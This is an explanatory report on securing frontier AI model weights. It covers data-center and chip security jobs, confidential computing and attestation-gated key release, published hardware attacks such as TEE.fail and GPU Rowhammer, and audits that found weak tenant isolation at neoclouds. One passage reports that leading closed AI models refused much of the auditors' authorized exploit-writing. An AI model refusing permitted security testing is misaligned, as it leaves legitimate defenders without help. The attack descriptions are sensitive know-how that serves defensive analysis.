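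The job in Amazon's advert *Data Center Security Specialist, Data Center Security* (2026) includes inspecting the site, supporting the contractor's guards and checking that vendors do what their work orders specify. This work protects the physical hardware, including any AI lab's servers in the building, though the advert contains nothing about AI labs.

A similar job at AWS includes a task more directly related to protecting model weights. The employee enforces the rules of the "Red Zone," the site's strictest security area, and wipes or destroys old disks, which could still hold an unencrypted checkpoint if they came from a training cluster. Amazon's policy requires staff to securely decommission any disk that has held customer data before it leaves the company's control. The policy's effectiveness depends on accurate records of where each disk went, and this employee works with those records.

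#### When the attacker is already inside

Google plans for attackers who are allowed on the data-center floor and are within arm's reach of a server, such as a guard or technician who has turned against the company (Google, 2024). In an ordinary data center, such a person could plug a USB stick into an open port. Google removes or disables ports it doesn't need and locks the rest in firmware. It also checks storage for signs of tampering, and in some places it keeps racks in locked enclosures with alarms.

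If the sensors detect that someone has opened both an enclosure door and the server inside it, Google's software may treat this as a serious attack. It can then automatically wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work to other machines. Engineers design this system to add a layer of protection between the building's guards and the server's software. Google's data centers hold Google DeepMind's models and some of Anthropic's, so this work could matter a lot for protecting frontier weights. But Google doesn't list which racks have enclosures, and it gives no test results to support its claim that an intruder who reaches a machine can't extract any data.

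Automatic wiping may be harder to use on a training cluster. The chips in a large training run depend on one another, so isolating a single rack could stall the rest, and a false alarm could be expensive. Security engineers would have to work out with the lab when the system may interrupt a run, and how to keep staff from switching it off if it interrupts runs too often.

#### Power, cooling and classified sites

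Other staff protect operational technology, the computers that control power, cooling and doors. In CoreWeave's advert for a *Senior Network Security Engineer, Operational Technology* (2026), the engineer lists the devices on these networks and their risks, separates the networks from one another, and hires or joins teams that try to break into them. The engineer also writes and tests plans for recovering from an attack. This work mostly defends against sabotage. CoreWeave names AI labs among its customers, so the job protects frontier AI fairly directly, even though the engineer may never touch a model.

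Amazon also runs data centers for classified government work. Its advert *Data Center Physical Security Manager, US ADC Data Center Security* (2026) is for a manager who directs guards, looks after classified material and writes plans for transporting it. The work serves US intelligence agencies, so it has little direct connection to commercial frontier models. But the SL5 standard borrows from the intelligence agencies' rules for buildings, and Amazon already employs people who run sites under strict government rules. A young lab would find it hard to gain that experience quickly.

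### Chipmakers

Amazon designs its own AI accelerators. In an advert for a manager of its hardware security team, AWS says it wants the new hire to influence designs "from chip architecture through deployment." The team sets security requirements for Trainium and other chips, including requirements for the root of trust and memory protection. For example, it decides how chips should encrypt the data they send to each other and how to stop attackers from learning secrets from the chips' power use.

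This is some of the provider-side work most clearly connected to frontier weights, since Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium and the SL5 standard specifies the same encrypted links. But a security engineer has to persuade the chip designers, who have other priorities such as speed and cost, and an advert can't show how often the security team succeeds.

Nvidia has advertised for a GPU security architect. The job might suit someone interested in startup checks, managing secret keys, or attacks that deliberately cause errors in a chip. An architect works on the lowest layer of the stack, where a mistake can end up in every chip of the same design. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and several other labs use some, so the architect's work affects most frontier AI development, as well as universities, banks and anyone else who buys the same product.

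#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Nvidia also employs people to attack its own designs. Its job advert *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* (2026) describes a role finding weaknesses in new GPUs and other chips, and building tools to automate the search. The findings are most useful before tapeout, while the circuit can still be changed.

Another job at Nvidia deals with flaws in firmware and software. The researcher shows that an attack is possible and works with developers on the fix. Outside researchers also report flaws, and some earn rewards through bug bounty programs. In either case, someone at the chipmaker has to reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. Then the developers write and sign an update. A lab may still be exposed until whoever runs the machines installs that update. The firmware engineer at CoreWeave works on getting updates installed.

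Chipmakers and cloud providers overlap somewhat. Nvidia's *Senior Engineering Manager, Infrastructure Security Engineering* (2026) is an August advert for a job at DGX Cloud, its AI supercomputing service. The manager leads people who secure running infrastructure, which is closer to a job at CoreWeave than to one at a chip designer.

#### Inspecting the factories

Amazon's *Security Assessor, AWS Hardware Supply Chain Security* (2026) may be the most traditional security job on this list. The assessor spends at least 60 percent of the time traveling to suppliers' factories and Amazon's own sites. On a visit, the assessor inspects cameras, storage areas and the factory's computer networks, and checks how the supplier controls the software it loads onto the hardware. The job also covers security during transport. The assessor then recommends fixes and works with the supplier on them.

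The assessor's work protects hardware before Amazon installs it. The findings apply to Amazon's global fleet, so AI labs benefit only as some of Amazon's many customers. Success is also difficult to measure, because an assessor who never finds a hidden device may have prevented one or missed one.

### Labs are hiring for the same work

Some of these jobs now exist at the labs themselves. Anthropic is starting to run its own machines, and its advert for a *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) calls for at least eight years of experience managing machines at the scale of a hyperscaler. The engineer builds software that keeps a server from entering service, returning from repair or leaving the site until it passes certain checks, so a technician's word that a repaired machine is safe would no longer be enough.

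Anthropic admits to applicants that it needs this work because many of its security rules currently "depend on procedural compliance rather than technical enforcement", meaning they work if everyone follows them. Amazon says its Nitro controls don't depend on people following rules. The two statements aren't strictly comparable, because Amazon is describing a mature product to customers and Anthropic is describing unfinished work to applicants. But they suggest that moving models from a hyperscaler to a lab's own machines does not automatically make them safer.

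Labs also hire people to check on their partners. Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)* oversees security on sites under construction, including contractor vetting, and then decides whether the company that will operate the site is ready. The lead looks for evidence that the company has enough guards, working alarms and proper procedures, and can refuse to sign off. Anthropic's *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* deals with sites already running, both owned and colocation. Anthropic wants someone who has run physical security for a hyperscaler or a large colocation company, but doesn't require AI experience.

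OpenAI's job advert *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) is for an engineer who secures building-control and computer networks, audits them repeatedly and assesses risks from suppliers. OpenAI is also designing its own chips, and its advert *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* is for a job much like one at a chipmaker. The engineer sets the security requirements for OpenAI's hardware from early design through manufacture to repair and disposal, and tests that a chip's debugging ports stay locked once it is in service.

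A security engineer at an AI lab works on the lab's own models every day. Anthropic (2026), for example, described in September a security team that designs the cryptography protecting the company's model weights and training data. An engineer at Amazon or Nvidia usually works less directly on any one model, but one piece of their work can protect several labs that rent the same kind of machine.

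### Pay and conditions

The labs offer higher base salaries than the clouds in adverts from the same months.

| Month in 2026 | Employer | Job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Amazon | Platform security, Austin | $159,300–202,400 |
| April | Nvidia | Attacks on chip designs | $184,000–356,500 |
| April | OpenAI | Data-center security, main cities | $293,000–385,000 |
| April | Anthropic | Data-center security | $320,000–405,000 |
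| August | CoreWeave | Building-control networks | $164,000–242,000 |
| August | Nvidia | GPU security architect, two grades | $152,000–287,500 |
| August | Anthropic | Security of new data centers | $290,000–365,000 |

Location explains only part of the pay gap between OpenAI and Amazon in April. OpenAI pays less outside San Francisco, Seattle and New York, but its lowest regional range starts at $234,400, well above the top of Amazon's range in Austin.

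Experience probably explains more of the difference in pay. OpenAI asks for at least 15 years in security, and Anthropic asks for at least eight in its narrower field. Amazon calls its job senior but asks for a minimum of two years in at least two relevant specialties. CoreWeave asks for at least five years in network security. Amazon's May advert in Seattle, which offers $136,000 to $184,000, is open to people with as little as two years of experience. These pay ranges therefore don't show what the same person would earn at each company.

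The pay gap with the labs also depends on the specialty. Amazon's *Senior Software Development Engineer, EC2 Nitro* pays $168,100 to $227,400 in Seattle, which is modest next to lab pay given how much depends on Nitro. CoreWeave pays somewhat more, offering $188,000 to $275,000 both for a firmware engineer, advertised in March, and for the in-house attacker in *Offensive Security Engineer* (2026). Nvidia offers up to $425,500 for someone who attacks firmware and software, more than any of the lab jobs here. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* starts at $205,000, despite asking for 15 years of experience.

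The job board that carried Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026) calculated a median of $210,000 from 112 security-engineer salaries, compared with $320,000 for Anthropic's position. All these figures leave out some or all of the bonuses and shares that employees may receive. Amazon, CoreWeave, Nvidia and OpenAI offer shares, and the value of those shares could change how the employers rank on pay.

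#### Who can apply

Amazon's classified sites have the strictest hiring requirements. The physical security manager must be a US citizen with an active Top Secret clearance, and must later obtain a higher clearance that involves a polygraph test. Applicants for Amazon's *Security Engineer, AWS Security Incident Response* (2026) in Sydney must have an Australian government clearance or be able to get one.

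Export-control law affects some ordinary commercial jobs too. CoreWeave's building-control engineer needs access to export-controlled technical information. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum qualify. Others may need a government license, and CoreWeave warns that it may choose not to apply for one. OpenAI also tells applicants for its hardware security job that they may need a particular legal status. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas for its data-center posts, though it can't do so for every role or candidate.

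None of the commercial adverts from Amazon, CoreWeave or Fluidstack for people who secure servers, firmware or building controls describes vetting like that in the SL5 standard, though the companies may do some of it after making an offer. Fluidstack's public conditions for the engineer who would secure every server in its fleet are quite ordinary, and the company says it will consider applicants with arrest and conviction records where the law provides for this.

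## Designs and laboratory attacks: whether hardware can keep a machine's owner from the weights

Vetting every technician to the SL5 standard would be slow and expensive, and the commercial adverts give little sign that providers do it. Confidential computing would let labs depend less on vetting, because the server's chips would keep the weights from the people who own and run the machine.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, describes how a lab could run a finished model this way. The design assumes that an attacker already controls everything outside a small protected area, including the server's operating system, its storage and the network. It also treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker, a point that RAND's security levels leave unclear. It doesn't cover training or backups, so it wouldn't stop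 a thief who finds an unencrypted checkpoint elsewhere.

### How the key reaches the right machine

The processor in a confidential server encrypts the memory of the protected area with a temporary key. That key is gone after a restart, and machines in a large fleet restart all the time, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out. The lab therefore needs a lasting key for the weights, and a way to send it only to machines that run the right software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works roughly like this:

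1. The lab encrypts the weights and copies the encrypted file to the provider's storage. The key stays in a key-management service.
2. The provider's software starts the protected area on a server. The industry calls this area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The operating system and the virtualization software can't read its memory, and it has only one channel to the outside.
3. As the software in the protected area starts, the root of trust measures it, which means calculating a short fingerprint of the code.
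4. The hardware signs a document that lists the fingerprints. This document is the attestation. It also contains a public encryption key that the protected area has just created. The matching private key never leaves the protected area.
5. The lab's key service checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's root of trust and compares the fingerprints with the ones the lab has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key for the weights with the public key from the attestation and sends the result back.
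6. The provider's programs pass this message along but can't read it. The protected area uses its private key to open the message, and then decrypts the weights.

The accelerator is a separate device, so the protection has to extend to it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on recent Nvidia hardware. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode and signs its own attestation. The protected area on the main processor then sends it the weights over an encrypted link.

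This arrangement has two protected areas, and a break-in at either one could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which only the accelerator gets the key and the main processor forwards data it can't read. The SL5 standard specifies something close to this.

### A key-release policy at work

Suppose a lab rents servers from a neocloud and writes a policy with five conditions. Two servers request the key. The values below are invented.

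| Condition in the policy | Server A reports | Server B reports |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's signature is genuine | Yes | Yes |
| Processor firmware is version 12 or later | 12 | 12 |
| Debugging is off | Off | Off |
| The model-loading software has the fingerprint 7c1e… | 7c1e… | e94b… |
| The accelerators are in confidential mode with approved firmware | Yes | Yes |
| **Response of the key service** | **Sends the key** | **Refuses and logs the request** |

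Someone has added a small program to server B that copies memory to a disk. Changing even one character of the software produces a completely different fingerprint, so the key service rejects small changes as well as large ones. Server B still has the encrypted weights but can't use them. Submitting server A's attestation instead would also fail, because only server A could open the reply.

The same thing happens if the change is innocent. If an engineer updates a driver inside the protected software, no server running the new version gets the key until the lab approves its fingerprint. The lab must also remove the old fingerprint. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, get the key with a genuine attestation, and exploit whatever flaw the update was supposed to fix. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call such attacks potentially "devastating." They also warn against releasing the key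 while debugging is on, because debugging tools let an outsider watch the program.

A matching fingerprint proves that the approved software is running, but that software could still leak the weights. The lab therefore has to read the source code. It also has to check that the finished program comes from that code, since whoever builds the program could add malicious code. One solution is a build process that always produces the same program from the same code, so that the lab and the provider can each build it and compare fingerprints.

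#### Who controls the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights, so the location of the key service matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three possible locations.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, and it may already be able to check attestations. But an intruder who takes over the lab's administrator account could change the key-release policy with one edit and decrypt the weights directly. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service.

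A lab can instead run the key service on its own machine. The provider then no longer controls the policy, but the lab has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly, and both are hard engineering problems.

The key service can also run inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It's awkward because some protected areas have no permanent storage, so a restart could wipe the key.

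A lab can log every decryption and keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A thief could still steal the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak.

### What the chips offer

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, shipped with confidential computing in 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the accelerators, the commands that start each calculation, and the traffic among the accelerators in a server.

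The largest product in Nvidia's current generation, Rubin, is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 accelerators. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes it as the first platform to extend Nvidia's protection across a whole rack, with encryption on every connection. An unencrypted connection between two accelerators could leak part of a frontier model. Very large jobs also send data between racks, which Asad and Grunseid consider harder under confidential computing but didn't measure.

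In October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models use confidential computing on whole rented servers and manage the software themselves. Nvidia already offered versions for virtual machines and containers (packaged programs that share an operating system). Sina's launch report, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), also says that Nvidia has extended confidential computing to Blackwell racks with 72 accelerators. CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius and Nscale support Nvidia's confidential computing in their clouds, and Google Cloud is adding it to one of its Blackwell products.

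Google says it runs its own TPUs inside protected enclaves for a service called Private AI Compute. Google operates that service itself, so this doesn't show that a lab renting TPUs gets the same protection. For accelerators without built-in protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching the chip to the protected area on the main processor so that nothing else on the server can reach the chip. They warn that this is "not airtight," partly because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

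Amazon relies on its Nitro System to keep its staff away from data on Trainium. Amazon designs the hardware, writes the software and operates the site, so a lab that doubts Amazon gets less reassurance from Nitro than from a rented Nvidia server. There, the signatures come from Nvidia and the maker of the main processor, and usually neither company runs the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders have trouble verifying controls like Nitro's, though they point to NCC Group's review of the system.

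These differences limit what confidential computing can do for Anthropic in particular, because its models run on four companies' chips and a thief would presumably target the chips with the weakest protection.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran AI models on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, first with the protection on and then with it off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing low overhead, though they also report high overhead.

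| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| The same model on eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| One accelerator, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the delay comes from communication, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor gives the accelerator a task. One model needed about 185 tasks for each step in producing text, which added more than two milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 and cut throughput by a third. Most of this delay disappears if the software sends the tasks to the accelerator in one bundle.

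Encrypting the traffic between accelerators slows those connections by another 10 to 18 percent, and better software can't recover the lost speed. This slows training more than inference because accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the weights during training.

Other figures for the slowdown differ mainly because the setups differ. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98 percent of normal performance. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the overhead on Nvidia's H200 is high for small batches of requests and falls as batches grow. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites added delays of roughly 10 to 20 percent and says this is why most inference still runs without the protection. If Asad and Grunseid are right, most companies could avoid much of the slowdown in inference by changing their software.

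Protecting training is harder to justify. If a 10 to 13 percent slowdown had applied to Gemini Ultra's training run, which cost nearly $200 million, Google would have needed roughly $22 million to $30 million more computing. Frontier training also uses thousands of servers, and it isn't safe to extrapolate to that scale from a single-server test.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model runs slowly. Nvidia switches off precise timers and much of its performance-measuring software in this mode, because an attacker could use the same tools engineers rely on to learn about the protected data.

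### Reading server memory for under $1,000

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security for granted. Other researchers have tried to break it.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack on the main processors used in confidential servers. The team placed a device between a processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built its device from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and thinks a hobbyist could do the same.

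The attack works because these processors produce the same encrypted result whenever a program writes the same data to the same place in memory. Someone watching the connection can recognize repeated values without being able to read them, and can sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted the weaker method when it raised the limit to a terabyte for servers.

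The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. On the Intel machines, they extracted a key that the processor uses to authenticate its attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machines as fully up to date and trustworthy. The key let them sign false attestations for machines with no protection. On the AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected area. They believe the problem affects nearly every confidential-computing product for servers then on sale.

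They also got past Nvidia's protection without attacking an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer and presented it with their forged Intel attestation. Two AI applications accepted the combination and ran without protection.

A forged attestation would satisfy every condition in the invented policy above, because the attacker could fill in whatever fingerprint the lab expects. The key service would then send the attacker the key for the weights. Chuang and colleagues attacked blockchain systems and small AI applications, not a frontier model, but some of these targets depended on attestation in much the same way.

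The Hacker News (2025) reported that two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks before TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, TEE.fail was the first such attack to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

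A lab could still make the forgery much less useful by trusting only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Some blockchain companies are introducing lists of such processors, and others check that a machine belongs to a recognized cloud. A list would stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its key at home and impersonating a data center. The attacker would instead have to get at a processor inside the provider's building, which would exclude most outsiders but not the provider's own staff.

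#### The accelerator's memory

Jain and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. The mode controls which programs may read that memory, but someone who could physically read it would get the weights. The SL5 standard also treats this memory as unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the data there as encrypted, but their own list of what Nvidia encrypts contains only connections between devices.

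Reading an accelerator's memory is presumably much harder than recording the traffic to ordinary server memory, because the memory is sealed inside the accelerator's package. Researchers have had more success with the connection between the processor and the accelerator. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that perfectly reconstructed neural networks from recordings of that connection alone. Confidential computing encrypts the connection and should stop this attack, but most servers don't have it switched on.

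Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy, CloakLM, that works without special hardware. It scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory in a random order, so someone who copies the memory gets them out of order. They say the aim is to make theft harder, not impossible. An attacker who takes over the server's operating system can find the order and undo the scrambling.

### Flipped bits and side channels

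Some attacks need only a program running on the same hardware as the victim. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory cells over and over, which can disturb neighboring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. An attacker who flips the right bit can change the records of which program may use which part of memory.

*GPUBreach* (2026) did this on GPUs and could then read and change any of the GPU's memory. On a workstation, the attacking program stole encryption keys from another program in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The success rate was low because each key stayed in memory for less than a thousandth of a second, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds. Weights stay in memory for as long as the model is in use, so a thief would have plenty of time to copy them.

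However, the attacker has to share a GPU with the victim, and a lab that rents whole servers doesn't share its accelerators with other customers. The type of memory may matter too, since *PAGE404* (2026) cites a similar attack, GeForge, on the memory used in graphics cards, while frontier models usually run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory. *PAGE404* itself describes another way to break the isolation between GPU users, by exploiting how the hardware moves blocks of memory. These results are more worrying for customers who share GPUs than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

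Side channels leak information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes one between separate GPUs in the same server, which affect each other's timing because they share the server's main memory. Such a signal may reveal something about a neighbor's work, but that is far less than copying terabytes of weights. However, Unmitigated Risk lists one side-channel attack from 2024, HyperTheft, that did extract model weights. Like TEE.fail, it worked by observing encrypted memory.

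Most remedies for these attacks come from chipmakers and providers. A chipmaker can add error correction or change how the chip assigns memory, and a provider can stop customers from sharing a GPU.

### What the chipmakers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix for TEE.fail, SC Media reported. Both companies regard physical attacks as outside what their products promise to stop, and their documents said so before the attack. Chuang and colleagues conclude that customers have to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

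This fits poorly with how companies sell the technology. Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* tells customers that even administrators "with full system privileges" can't reach the data or models inside a confidential virtual machine. That may be accurate for an administrator working remotely, but it's less reassuring if the administrator can also open the server.

How much protection a lab gets from the people who work for its provider therefore depends on what access they have.

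| Person at the provider | Access | Would today's protection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator | The server's software | Probably, unless there is a flaw in the chips, their firmware or the lab's program |
| Technician without an administrator account | The hardware | Uncertain, because TEE.fail also required control of the operating system |
| Technician with an administrator account, or the two working together | Both | No, on the Intel and AMD processors that the researchers broke |
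| The company's management, or a government that can compel it | Both, for as long as needed | No, on the same processors |

Remote administrators are probably the largest group on this list, and an outside hacker who steals an administrator's password has the same access. Confidential computing would help a great deal against both. But at SL4 and above, RAND wants the protected area to resist physical attacks, which current products don't do reliably.

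The chipmakers' position leaves defense against physical attacks to the provider's security staff. Someone who wants to repeat TEE.fail in a data center has to get to the right server, take it out of service, fit the device and gain control of the operating system, all without being noticed. A provider can make this difficult by giving physical access and operating-system access to different people, sending two people to every repair, and inspecting servers before they return to service. Google's alarms for opened racks and servers would also help. None of this works against a hostile provider, because the provider also controls the guards and the logs.

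The lab can limit the damage by using different keys for different servers. If every server decrypts the weights with the same key, an insider who compromises one server can decrypt any copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with a single key. A thief needs only one copy, however, and separate keys wouldn't protect the one on the compromised server.

### A sealed module for weights

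One proposal is to build hardware that protects weights even from someone who has physical possession of the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a "tamper-proof secure weight module" among the ten most important projects in AI security, a selection based on the views of more than 20 experts. The paper defines the module as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs.

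Banks already use something similar on a small scale, called a hardware security module. This sealed device stores secret keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Many of these modules erase the keys if someone tries to open the case. A module for weights would have to protect terabytes of data in the same way, and it would need accelerators inside the seal, since they have to read the weights to produce an answer. The server outside would handle only encrypted weights, so a device attached to its memory, like the one in TEE.fail, would record nothing that reveals them.

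Building such a module would be difficult. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single accelerator used up to about 700 watts, so power and cooling would have to pass through the seal without giving an attacker a way in. Frontier models also need many accelerators at once, so either the module would have to be very large or several modules would have to exchange encrypted data. A technician couldn't open a sealed module to replace one faulty part, and a sensor that wiped the module by mistake would interrupt service.

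The seal also wouldn't stop the software inside from leaking the weights, or a factory worker from adding a back door before the case is sealed. A module would shift much of the trust from the data center's technicians to the module's designers and manufacturers. There are probably fewer of them, and the lab could inspect their work before the hardware goes into use. But one successful attack at the factory could affect every module.

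### Who serves models this way

The clearest examples of frontier models under confidential computing are on customers' premises, where the lab needs to protect its weights from the customer rather than a cloud provider. Google offers its Gemini models on Nvidia Blackwell hardware in customers' data centers. The announcement, in Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises*, promises to keep customers' questions private and protect the model from unauthorized access. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that SpaceXAI and Dell use the same technology to protect SpaceXAI's weights on customers' premises. Both descriptions come from companies that sell these products, and neither includes a security test.

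Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, offers a service that it says neither its own staff nor cloud providers can see inside. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can check it. Cohere also plans to use Confidential Bare Metal. Nvidia aims that product at frontier labs, but Cohere is the only model developer that Sina names in connection with its launch.

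Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it protects its main services from its cloud providers in this way. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes how to do it but does not say that Anthropic does. In the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, one author estimates about a 70 percent chance that both companies will launch confidential services by mid-2027.

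The supporting tools are also at an early stage. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses made-up attestations instead of ones from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). This can show how the rules work, but not whether a provider's technician could get around them.

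## Audits of working AI clouds

If a lab doesn't use confidential computing, the security of its weights depends on things like how well the cloud provider separates its customers and how quickly it updates its software. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested both in 2026 for ClusterMAX, its ratings of companies that rent out accelerators. From April to July, its testers examined 32 clusters at 25 providers in detail. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) published the security findings in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* on August 30, ahead of the ratings.

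### Testing as a customer

The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers used them with an ordinary customer's access, which on many AI clouds includes administrator rights on the rented servers. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws and checked which other machines their own servers could reach. They also interviewed providers and customers about things a customer can't see, such as how a provider manages firmware.

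The testers looked only for problems that were already public, some for more than three years. To prove that an attack would work, they sometimes had to write a program that carried it out. The leading closed AI models refused much of this work, so the testers mostly wrote the code by hand or with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, as an attacker could. The tests therefore give a rough idea of how these clouds would do against the weaker attackers on RAND's scale, but a state could still breach a cloud that passed.

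The testers ran attack code from one customer account against another only when they owned both. On one network, they could see other customers' machines, so they stopped and told the provider.

### What they could reach

Each of these faults turned up at one or more providers.

| Part of the cloud | Fault | What a customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Server management | Customers could reach the BMC network | See information about other customers |
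| Ordinary network | No separate virtual network for each customer | See information about other customers |
| Fast network between servers | Missing or wrong security keys | List other customers' machines |
| Storage | Wrong access rules | See information about other customers |
| Monitoring | One credential that worked for every customer | Read everyone's logs and measurements |
| Control software | Several customers on the same servers, with old software | Run code in another customer's account |
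| Containers | An old flaw that the provider had not fixed | Take over the machine underneath |

The testers often saw only descriptive information, such as the names of other customers' machines, but at some providers they could also read other customers' data. The exposed customers included banks, telecom companies, universities and AI labs. Nanos and colleagues do not name them.

The testers could see the most machines on a network that used InfiniBand, a fast type of connection common in AI clusters. A provider separates customers on InfiniBand by giving each one a "partition key," and machines can see only others that hold the same key. Every machine also holds a default key unless someone removes it. One provider had created a new key for the testers' servers but left the default key active. A single query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers and some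 to the provider's internal systems. This test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round.

On another provider's network, the testers could see 80 machines but couldn't get their own four to communicate properly. The provider said it had rushed to get the cluster ready. One of the provider's keys gave administrator access to every server in that cluster without a password, so anyone who stole it would have had the same access.

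An attacker who can see the name of another customer's machine learns where to try next, though the name alone doesn't let them read the machine's memory. If the name is visible, one of the barriers between customers has already failed.

### One credential for everyone's logs

Cloud providers usually give customers a web page with graphs of their machines' status. At one provider, this page showed the testers someone else's machine by mistake. The provider corrected the page, but the testers kept looking and found a much bigger problem behind it.

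The provider kept all its customers' logs and measurements in one database. The page fetched data with a credential that could read the whole database, then showed each customer only their own data. The testers used that credential to query the database directly and got data about every customer, including the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing, which has one of the world's ten largest economies.

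The design error was to separate customers in the user interface instead of in the database. Each customer therefore had access to every other customer's data.

The data included how busy each customer's chips were, how full its folders were, what its projects were called and how many requests its models were getting. Nanos and colleagues do not report reading any of the agency's files. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix. If the database had held a lab's records, an intruder could have learned where and when the lab was training a model, which would help in planning a theft or sabotage. The model's weights would not have been in the database.

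### Strangers on the same server

The most serious failure involved Kubernetes, a widely used program that decides which server in a cluster runs which container. One provider used free software from a company called vCluster to give each customer what looked like a private Kubernetes system. The customers got separate control software, but their containers still ran on the same physical servers.

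vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant for departments within one company, which have little reason to attack each other. For customers who are strangers, the company's documentation recommends giving each one its own servers. According to vCluster, most providers understand that every customer needs separate control software, but many think that rules are enough to keep customers' programs apart on shared servers.

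This provider had misconfigured the rule that should have blocked traffic between customers. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, and the program that manages containers on each server could be reached from the public internet. The testers found three possible ways to run code in another customer's account. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account that the provider had opened for them.

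One customer on these servers was a well-known company that runs open models for the public. An attacker could have read its users' questions and perhaps changed the answers. Changed answers are especially dangerous for people who use AI agents to write code, because an agent may run any commands in the answer on the user's computer.

None of these mistakes was unusual, but together they were so damaging because customers shared servers, which left little to stop an attacker after the first barrier failed. Even CoreWeave, a leading provider, used a similar design in an older product, which SemiAnalysis criticized for it in March 2025. According to vCluster, CoreWeave needed years and a large team to build its own replacement. A new neocloud can choose to give each customer separate servers quite cheaply before its first customer arrives, but switching later is expensive.

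### A known fix left uninstalled

The flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-23266 is in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that lets a container use a GPU. Just before a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program outside it, with full administrator rights. The old version of the helper accepted settings that the customer had written into the container, so a hostile customer could use them to make the helper run the customer's own code.

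The security company Wiz disclosed the flaw in 2025, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit by preventing such settings from reaching the helper. In 2026, the testers could still use the flaw to escape their containers at several providers.

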